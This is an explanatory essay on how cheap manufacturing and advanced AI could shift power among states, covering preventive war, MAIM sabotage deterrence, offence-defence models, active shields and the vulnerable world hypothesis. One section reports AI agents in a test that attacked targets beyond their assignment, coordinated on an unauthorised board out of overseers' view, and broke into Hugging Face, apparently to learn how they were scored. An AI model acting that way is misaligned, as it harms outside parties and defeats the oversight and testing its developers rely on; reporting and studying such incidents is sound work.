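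Gubrud concluded that countries would ultimately need an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", which could grow out of international law and leave local laws and customs alone. He wanted to start with a treaty banning weapons in orbit, rules for dividing the resources of the sea and space, and inspections that would reveal any large build-up. If the regime could enforce its decisions against the strongest powers, it would be a singleton by agreement. He thought the regime would have to be in place before a confrontation began, because few countries would accept inspectors during a crisis.

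### Why a country might fight before it grows weaker

Fear of the future can cause war even when both sides know the facts. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement reflecting those odds to a fight. One explanation for war is that they disagree about the odds, because each conceals its strength or bluffs. Another is that one of them can't trust the other to keep the settlement, which Fearon called a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many commitment problems.

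Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 comes over all later years combined. Today each has an even chance of winning a war that would settle the dispute permanently. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, then fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either country.

One of them is declining, and from next year it will have only a 10 per cent chance of winning. To keep the peace today, the rising country could hand over the whole 10 that this year brings and promise a generous share later. But next year, fighting will be worth 81 − 10 = 71 to the rising country, so it will not give up more than 19 of the remaining 90. The declining country can therefore expect at most 10 + 19 = 29 from peace, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

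| Declining country's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace | Can a deal hold? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30% | 10 | 40 | 47 | Yes |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 29 | No |
| 10% | 25 | 25 | 44 | Yes |
| 30% | 5 | 45 | 42 | No |

The rising country would promise more than 29 today, since a war now would damage it too. But the promise isn't believable, because no authority will hold the country to it once it is stronger. Peace becomes possible if the shift in power is smaller or the war more damaging.

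Self-copying factories and rapidly improving AI could both produce large, rapid shifts in power. Gubrud, who did not use Fearon's term, described two ways such shifts might lead to war. A country with fewer resources might begin its build-up early and in secret, then have to use its advantage before its richer rival caught up. Or an established superpower might attack a fast-growing newcomer while it still could. In both cases, the two countries might be equal when the war began.

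### Would the loss of trade matter?

Cheap local production might also remove a restraint on war. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, named nuclear deterrence and countries' dependence on trade with each other as two safeguards against a third world war. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, he argued, governments would have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud made the same prediction and added that trade would shrink just as new machines opened the oceans, Antarctica and space to mining. He thought disputes over those places could divide even friendly democracies.

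Research on trade and war gives this argument some support. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied pairs of countries between 1950 and 1985 and found fewer military disputes between those that traded more relative to the size of their economies. But Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covers 1870 to 1938, found that heavy trade dependence made disputes more likely. Both effects may be real, because countries that trade a lot have more to lose from war but also more to quarrel about.

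*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while their trade with everyone else makes it more likely, because each then depends less on the other. Complete self-sufficiency would also make war more likely, since neither country would need the other's trade.

Self-sufficiency could also remove a cause of war. Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while governments expect the trade to continue, and that a country which expects to lose vital supplies may fight for them. Japan did so in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil. A country that could make its own fuel and food would not have that reason to fight. It might still want more land, energy or materials, because those would remain scarce.

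Trade does not appear to have been decisive in whether great powers fought. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and went to war, while the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and did not. Treder seems to overstate the importance of trade as a safeguard, but it could matter in a close case by making war more costly. In the table above, a country whose chances will fall to 30 per cent can still reach a deal when war costs 10, but not when it costs 5.

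### Deterrence by sabotage

AI has revived these arguments in a different form. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that if one state came close to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), its rivals would not wait to see how it used the technology. The state might dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and everyone might die if it lost control, so the rivals would have a reason to wreck the project first.

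They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each government would know that a bid for dominance would probably fail and so would not make one. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

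Today's AI projects are easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come through supply chains that a great power could disrupt. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to preserve some of this vulnerability. They propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and limiting their defences, so that rivals don't fear a bid for dominance.

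### What rivals could see, and where they would draw the line

The threat works only if a state knows when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but may not show how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built with much less infrastructure than leading American developers used, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. A state could lose everything by missing such an advance, or start a war by mistaking a new commercial cloud service for a superintelligence project.

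Arnold adds that the same spies who measure a rival's progress can steal its methods, so a government may not tolerate them. Suspicion can also create the same first-strike instability with data centres as with bombers. If one government thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project, it has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows that, so it has more reason to attack too.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their own successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for ordinary activity. AI research can become automated gradually, so a rival may never find one step large enough to justify an attack.

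Waiting for full automation would also be risky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a line drawn there would come very close to the outcome it is supposed to prevent. An earlier line would catch ordinary products, because a model that gets better at programming generally gets better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has less information than they do. The proposal relies on threats to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a government may not know when to carry out its threats. The institute would rather limit chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

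Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could also explain their limits over time and use minor sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough to intervene.

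The comparison with the power grid is useful but incomplete. A vague threat may be enough to deter a country from attacking a rival's grid, because it loses almost nothing by leaving the grid alone. But if it stayed away from automated research, it would give up something its leaders might consider essential to their survival.

### Would sabotage work, or lead to war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If success were worth 100 times the resources an attempt takes, sabotage would need to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time for the attempt not to be worthwhile.

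MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model after an attack, switch off machines or move the work elsewhere. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects but did not stop them, though MIRI admits that the sample is small. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to stop its rival will have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

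Such threats might not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. In its discussion of MAIM, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

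Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects attacks has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate shows rivals what it intends. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Rivals would be afraid, badly informed and able to attack even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence.

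MAIM's defenders are right about the source of the danger, but this reduces MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) to a set of proposals for making likely conflicts less chaotic, which is less than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. It may help most by giving governments time to set up inspections. It also requires that there be only a few large targets. Once thousands of owners had copies of a self-copying factory, nobody could deter its spread by threatening to bomb them.

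### Who would attack first?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper posted in December 2025, predicts that countries behind in the AI race might attack the leader. It assumes that governments fail to agree on limits and that AI can eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Three outcomes can follow: the leader gains unchallengeable dominance, it loses control of its AI with disastrous results for everyone, or a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late to stop the leader.

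Rivals who are behind are likely to attack the leader if progress is predictable or the leader can't hide its work, because at some point they will realise that they will lose everything unless they act. They can't rely on the leader's promises of restraint, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. This is a commitment problem.

Arnold fears that rivals with too little information will attack by mistake, but in this model accurate information leads them to attack. These two dangers correspond to Fearon's two explanations for war. Better information from inspections can prevent a war that starts from a false alarm, but it can't make a leader's promises believable. Inspectors would therefore need the power to stop a project, or at least to warn others while they could still stop it easily.

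According to the executive summary of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), smaller countries could do little to avert any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea might withhold essential equipment, but that would help only until the superpowers learned to make it themselves, perhaps within a few years. Other countries might ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the winner would have to keep control of its AI, avoid a great war and then choose to respect its allies' independence.

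The three outcomes follow closely from the paper's assumptions. It assumes that rivals reach no agreement, which excludes the most obvious peaceful outcome, and that a lead can only grow, so rivals cannot catch up through copying or theft. The paper says the future is much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate research.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less pessimistic in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They compared three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into preventive war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Fearon's reasoning applies to this case too, because a monopolist loses relative power when a second country catches up. But the United States faced that prospect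 before the first Soviet atomic test and did not attack.

Opinion is divided even on whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers Perry World House commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could make relations between the powers more stable.

Other researchers want to make falling behind less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and want to strengthen the systems AI depends on so that attacking them achieves less.

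That is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which keeps AI projects vulnerable so that nobody dares to race too far ahead. The choice between them depends largely on whether a superintelligent rival could disarm a nuclear power. If a country that lost the race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it could deter the winner, and stronger protection for everyone's data centres would make a crisis safer. If it couldn't retaliate, protecting the leader's data centres would remove its last chance to stop the leader, giving it a reason to attack before the protection was finished.

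## Does cheap production favour attack or defence?

A country that is small or has lost the technological race can still keep its independence if defending itself costs much less than attacking it. Strategists call the relationship between these costs the offence-defence balance, and measure it by how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If an attacker needs to spend little, whoever produces most can absorb the rest, and even a peaceful government has reasons to strike early.

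### Jervis's four situations

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when states can make themselves safe without frightening each other. Often they can't, because when one country buys weapons for protection, its neighbour feels threatened and buys more, leaving both poorer and no safer. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence. A fortress alarms few neighbours because it can't be used to invade, but a tank is ambiguous because it can be used to invade or to stop an invasion.

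| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others, and crises turn into wars | Milder: new weapons make their owner much safer and its neighbour only slightly less safe |
| **They look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and others get warning of an attack, but aggression may still succeed | Doubly safe: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and attacks usually fail |

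Jervis thought most of history belonged in the milder case, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but an army that holds a fort can also leave it to attack. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case, partly because governments wrongly expected a quick victory for whoever moved first. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and if governments had known this, they could have dug in along their own borders.

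Nuclear weapons reverse these categories. No country can stop a large nuclear attack, but the weapons deter attack as a strong defence would, because the attacker would be destroyed in return. By the same logic, a system that protects cities against missiles is an offensive weapon, since its owner could attack without fearing retaliation.

Jervis also observed that anarchy would matter much less if all states were self-sufficient islands. The sea protected Britain, but Britain lived on imports, so it needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, and such a navy threatened every other country that had valuable trade. A country that made its own food, fuel and machines from local materials wouldn't need a navy for that purpose. Treder feared that self-sufficiency would remove a restraint on war, but it could also give countries one less reason to arm.

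### Can anyone measure the balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Critics doubt that anyone can calculate this ratio. The same weapon can serve both attack and defence, a skilful army can win with equipment that a less skilful one would waste, and governments often misjudge the balance. If the definition also includes geography, diplomacy and morale, it predicts nothing, because it amounts to the claim that conquest is likely when conquest is easy.

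In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) defended the theory but conceded much of this. He compared the balance to inflation, which everyone understands but no index captures perfectly. As a rough index, he imagined a yearly exercise at the US Army's training centre in California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to spend on any conventional weapons, and the attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded reliably. Changes in the ratio of the two budgets from one year to the next would show how technology had shifted the balance. The exercise would not show how leaders in past crises saw their chances. Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop looking for one balance and accept that they have several theories.

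The theory also has a weak record of explaining war. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but that beliefs about which it favoured had little effect on the likelihood of war.

That result matters less for whether a singleton forms, which depends on who would win a war as well as on whether one starts. Lynn-Jones lists the hypothesis that when technology makes attack cheap, states become fewer and larger, because territory is easy to conquer and only big states survive.

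### When more weapons help the defender

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much both sides spend, as well as on the ratio of their spending. Most definitions of the balance assume that only the ratio matters. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defence, it should need $6 million to beat $2 million. On that assumption, cheap production would change nothing as long as both sides had it.

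In their model of an invasion, ten roads cross a border, and each has room for at most ten brigades from each side. A defending brigade, fighting from cover, can stop two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker fills as many roads as it can.

| Brigades on each side | Defenders on each road | Roads attacked | Attacking brigades that break through |
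|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row, but the result changes with their size. A small defending army leaves some roads thinly defended, and the attacker can mass against a few of them. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough brigades on every road, and the attacker can't mass any further because the roads are full. At that point, an attacking army of 100 brigades would do no better than one of 50.

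France's Maginot Line covered part of its eastern frontier but not the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan exploited this gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

### A hundred hidden flaws

Software follows the same pattern. An attacker can use a flaw in a program only if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can then expect to have

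S = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, where A and D can't exceed N. If the program has 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

When both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits until each has found half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. The defender's last repairs do the most good, since going from 90 to 99 repairs out of 100 takes a tenth more effort and forces the attacker to work ten times as hard. But one flaw is often enough to break in. If the defender has repaired 99 of the 100 flaws and the attacker has also found 99, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found the one left unrepaired.

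In the model, all flaws are equally easy to find and no new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern would still hold if later flaws were harder to find. New flaws are a more serious problem. If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code, with at least as many flaws per line as before, the defender may never catch up.

Two searches by the same AI may also find some of the same flaws, which would help the defender. If they found exactly the same flaws, an attacker who searched no harder than the defender would find nothing usable. Publishing a good model could therefore help defenders, provided they ran it promptly. The side with more hardware can run more copies of the model and finish sooner. A big software company could search once and protect all its customers, while a government that distrusted foreign software would have to pay for its own search and might never complete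 it.

### Attack and repair in 2026

The evidence from 2026 covers attack more than defence. In September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

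These figures combine skill with willingness, so they don't isolate how much better the newer model is at breaking in. They also come from a simulation, like AISI's earlier results on company networks. Such results suggest that AI attacks are cheap to attempt, but they don't measure how often those attacks would beat a defender using equally good AI.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

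Hugging Face knew of the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. One case can't establish how often such attacks succeed, but it suggests a problem for deterrence. A government can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, and it might punish a rival for something the rival's leaders never ordered.

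The best controlled evidence on defence is slightly older, and it indicates that machines can both find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Automated systems that used language models searched widely used software into which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software, and supplied repairs for 11.

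A software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and it protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, a risk that Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out. Attackers have little time to exploit a browser that updates itself in hours, but much longer to exploit a hospital scanner or power station running software that nobody has touched for ten years. Restricting a model's cyber functions to trusted users for a while gives defenders time to search for flaws first, but it can't make the owners of old equipment install the fixes.

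### Missiles, drones and the cost of saturation

Cheap production pushes both sides towards the bottom of the tables above, where the defender wins. This works only if the defender can cover everything an attacker might hit. In missile defence it probably can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A missiles, and each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target. If every missile that survives hits the ship or city it was aimed at, the number of hits is

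H = A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, nine missiles get through on average. If both sides build ten times as many, 90 get through, even though the ratio is the same. To get back below nine, the defender needs 4,000 interceptors, twenty times as many as it started with. A defender with enough money might try to fill the sky so densely that nothing could pass, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

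A swarm of defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate its movements and attack several intruders in turn, so it might fill the space an attacker has to cross. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. On their account, larger swarms would help attackers first and might help defenders later.

The transition to saturation could also be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and small. The worst case lies between the two, where deterrence requires huge arsenals and any war is fought with them. Two countries whose factories were gradually getting cheaper could spend years in that intermediate range.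 If their factories doubled every three hours, they might pass through it in a day, with almost no time to reach an agreement. The model's finding that short wars are small also seems less reliable when one of the weapons is nuclear.

All of this assumes that only the number of weapons changes. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would probably also bring new kinds of weapons, and nobody can yet say whether those would favour attack or defence.

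### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed making defence win by building "active shields", automated or partly automated systems that protect without threatening. He worried about self-copying machines spreading through the environment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes his warning that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Such machines might be impossible to stop unless people had prepared for them. Drexler doubted that ordinary arms control, with its negotiated limits and checks, could cope with this technology, so he thought shields would eventually be essential.

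Drexler explained the idea through a space-based defence against nuclear missiles. The system would detect launches, judge whether they formed an attack, and destroy the missiles. If it fired only at large numbers of missiles at once, nobody could use it to blockade space. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's and keep it out of any general's daily control. It would then protect both sides. Democracies could build it alone and let foreign inspectors examine the design and components, or they could build it jointly with their rivals. Drexler thought either approach would create institutions that the world would later need for shields against nanotechnology.

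An impartial but imperfect shield can still favour whoever strikes first. Suppose it can fire 1,000 shots at each attack, and each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success. About 300 missiles from a first strike of 1,000 would get through. If those destroyed all but 100 of the victim's 1,000 missiles, the shield could fire ten shots at each missile in the reply, and almost certainly none would arrive. If the shield fired only at larger attacks, the reply would get through, but so would a first strike launched in small groups. This is Jervis's point about protecting cities, and it means that a half-finished shield could be more dangerous than none.

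A shield against tiny machines would face harder problems. It would have to be present wherever they might appear, act faster than they could copy themselves, and recognise unfamiliar designs. If it reacted too readily, it might destroy harmless machines or living things. It would also resemble the weapon it was meant to stop, since it would spread everywhere and destroy whatever it identified as hostile. In a 2004 piece for Nanotechnology Now, the novelist John Robert Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that his own alternative was also insane in its way.

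Control of the shield may be the hardest problem. Its list of targets would go out of date unless someone could update it for new threats, and whoever could do that could also aim the shield at a rival's factories. A working shield that no great power could switch off or evade could also determine by itself whether any of them could attack another. Drexler offered the shield as a way for rivals to live side by side, but a fully successful one might amount to a common authority above them, which is close to a thin singleton.

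### Speeding up defence selectively

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to strengthen defence without creating an authority of that kind. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argued that people should choose which technologies to accelerate, and favour those that help defenders. He called this "d/acc", where the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development. In his view, small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but where attack is easy people need a powerful protector or live in fear of each other. He therefore favours vaccines, clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and software that can be proven free of certain flaws.

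The usual reply is that most technologies serve both purposes. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which have to wait for the enemy to come to them, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. An AI system that finds flaws for a company to repair will find the same flaws for a thief. Research on vaccines can teach people how diseases spread and how to make them worse.

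Buterin's proposal can withstand this reply if some technologies favour defence more than others. An air filter could in principle protect a government that planned to release a disease, but it mostly protects people who have no such plan, and it can't harm anyone by itself. Patched software is similar. Missile interceptors and general-purpose AI agents favour defence much less clearly, so a policy of accelerating "defence" would do little to determine who gains from them. The proposal also depends on someone choosing to build defensive technologies, but a company in a race will build whatever sells, and a government that expects war may prefer weapons.

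### One balance for each domain

Which side cheap production favours depends on whether a defender can cover every point an attacker might use. That varies between kinds of conflict, so the evidence doesn't support a single answer.

| Domain | Side that cheap production seems to favour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attack at first, then defence for owners who repair quickly | A program has a limited number of flaws, but people keep adding code and delaying updates |
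| Biological | Attack, unless defences work against many diseases at once | The number of possible diseases is vast, while the number of people and buildings is limited |
| Conventional war on land | Defence, once both sides can fill the front | An attacker can fit only so many forces into one place |
| Missiles against fixed targets | Attack | Interceptors have to increase much faster than missiles |
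| Space | Attack near the Earth, perhaps defence far from it | Satellites have nowhere to hide, while great distances give time to react |

Policy could change the biological entry more than any other. A vaccine stops one disease, so an attacker can choose another, but clean air protects against almost any airborne disease. A world with very cheap factories could make enough air-cleaning equipment for every school, office and train. Defenders would then have a limited number of places to equip, instead of having to prepare for each airborne disease separately.

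Strong defences on land do not guarantee a country's independence, because an attacker will choose the domain where the defender is weakest. A country with an unbreakable land frontier is still vulnerable if a rival can shut down its electricity, and one with secure computers can still lose its satellites.

Powerful offensive weapons favour a singleton only if they let the winner disarm the loser. Nuclear and biological weapons can destroy a country without making it obey, and a country that could retaliate after being hit will deter most attackers, so these weapons tend to preserve independent powers or end in catastrophe. A cyberattack that disabled an enemy's missiles, or sensors that found all its submarines, would be far more useful to anyone trying to rule the world.

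Strong defence favours independent powers, including small ones, provided that they all have it. If one power gets it first, it has the opposite effect, because that power can attack while protected and its rivals are still exposed. If a leader had fixed the flaws in its own software and could stop most missiles six months before anyone else could do either, those six months would be its best chance of conquest. Sharing defensive technology quickly would shorten that period, and a leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would have good reason to share it.

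## What if small groups could cause mass destruction?

A leader that shares its defences can reassure rival governments, because each of them has cities it wants to protect. But the threat of retaliation won't stop a small group that wants destruction for its own sake and whose members don't mind dying. If a cheap technology let such groups kill millions, everyone else might decide that independence had become too dangerous and accept a common authority. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known version of this argument.

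### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed blessings or do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

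Szilard would have wanted secrecy, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. If 1,000 people knew it, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that at least one would reveal it in the first year would be 63 per cent. Some might do so without malice, believing that publishing would help people prepare.

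Once the method became known, governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity under constant police surveillance. In his pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one remaining can build them.

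Real nuclear bombs are difficult to build because the fissile material is hard to make, which nobody in 1933 could have known. The amount of energy is not the obstacle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly how the world works now, and it has three parts:

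- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's condition includes both anarchy among states and the lack of complete control within them. For example, no state has eliminated murder, though every state forbids it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

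### Who would cause the disaster?

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | His imagined example | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | So many people have the means that a few with extreme motives are bound to be among them |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Whoever attacks first gains or avoids ruin |
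| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of ordinary people | Each gains a little from an act that does slight harm |
| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into exotic matter | Researchers acting in good faith | They have overlooked the danger |

Gubrud feared the instability of a safe first strike between countries with self-copying factories. Wide access matters most for easy nukes, where the danger comes from the number of people who could use them.

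An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one small, bulky nuclear bomb. But if it were a disease that could kill billions, a single success would be enough to threaten civilisation, which he thinks would probably last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

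### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose N actors could each cause a disaster, and each does so in any given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Number of actors | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance within 50 years | Years until a disaster is as likely as not |
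|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost certain | 0.7 |

Actors are equally trustworthy in every row, but a world that is quite safe with a hundred of them becomes unlivable with a million.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this reasoning to genetic engineering. In eight years, more than 1.5 million people published at least one scientific article involving genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 published five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each of those 180,000 people has a one in a million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which gives civilisation a median lifespan of 3.8 years. If creating such a plague also required the staff and equipment of a large organisation, far fewer actors could do it. With 2,755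 actors, the median rises to 251 years.

Sotos also calculated that for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the number of actors times each one's yearly chance of ending it can't exceed about 0.0007. Two nuclear superpowers would meet this limit if each had at most a one in 2,900 chance per year of starting the final war. With 180,000 actors, each one's yearly chance would have to be below one in 260 million. The number of actors could rise for good reasons. Sotos imagines a world with as many hospitals per person as the European Union, where perhaps a million staff might engineer viruses every working day to treat patients.

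These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured p, and writing five articles on genetics doesn't make someone able to end civilisation.

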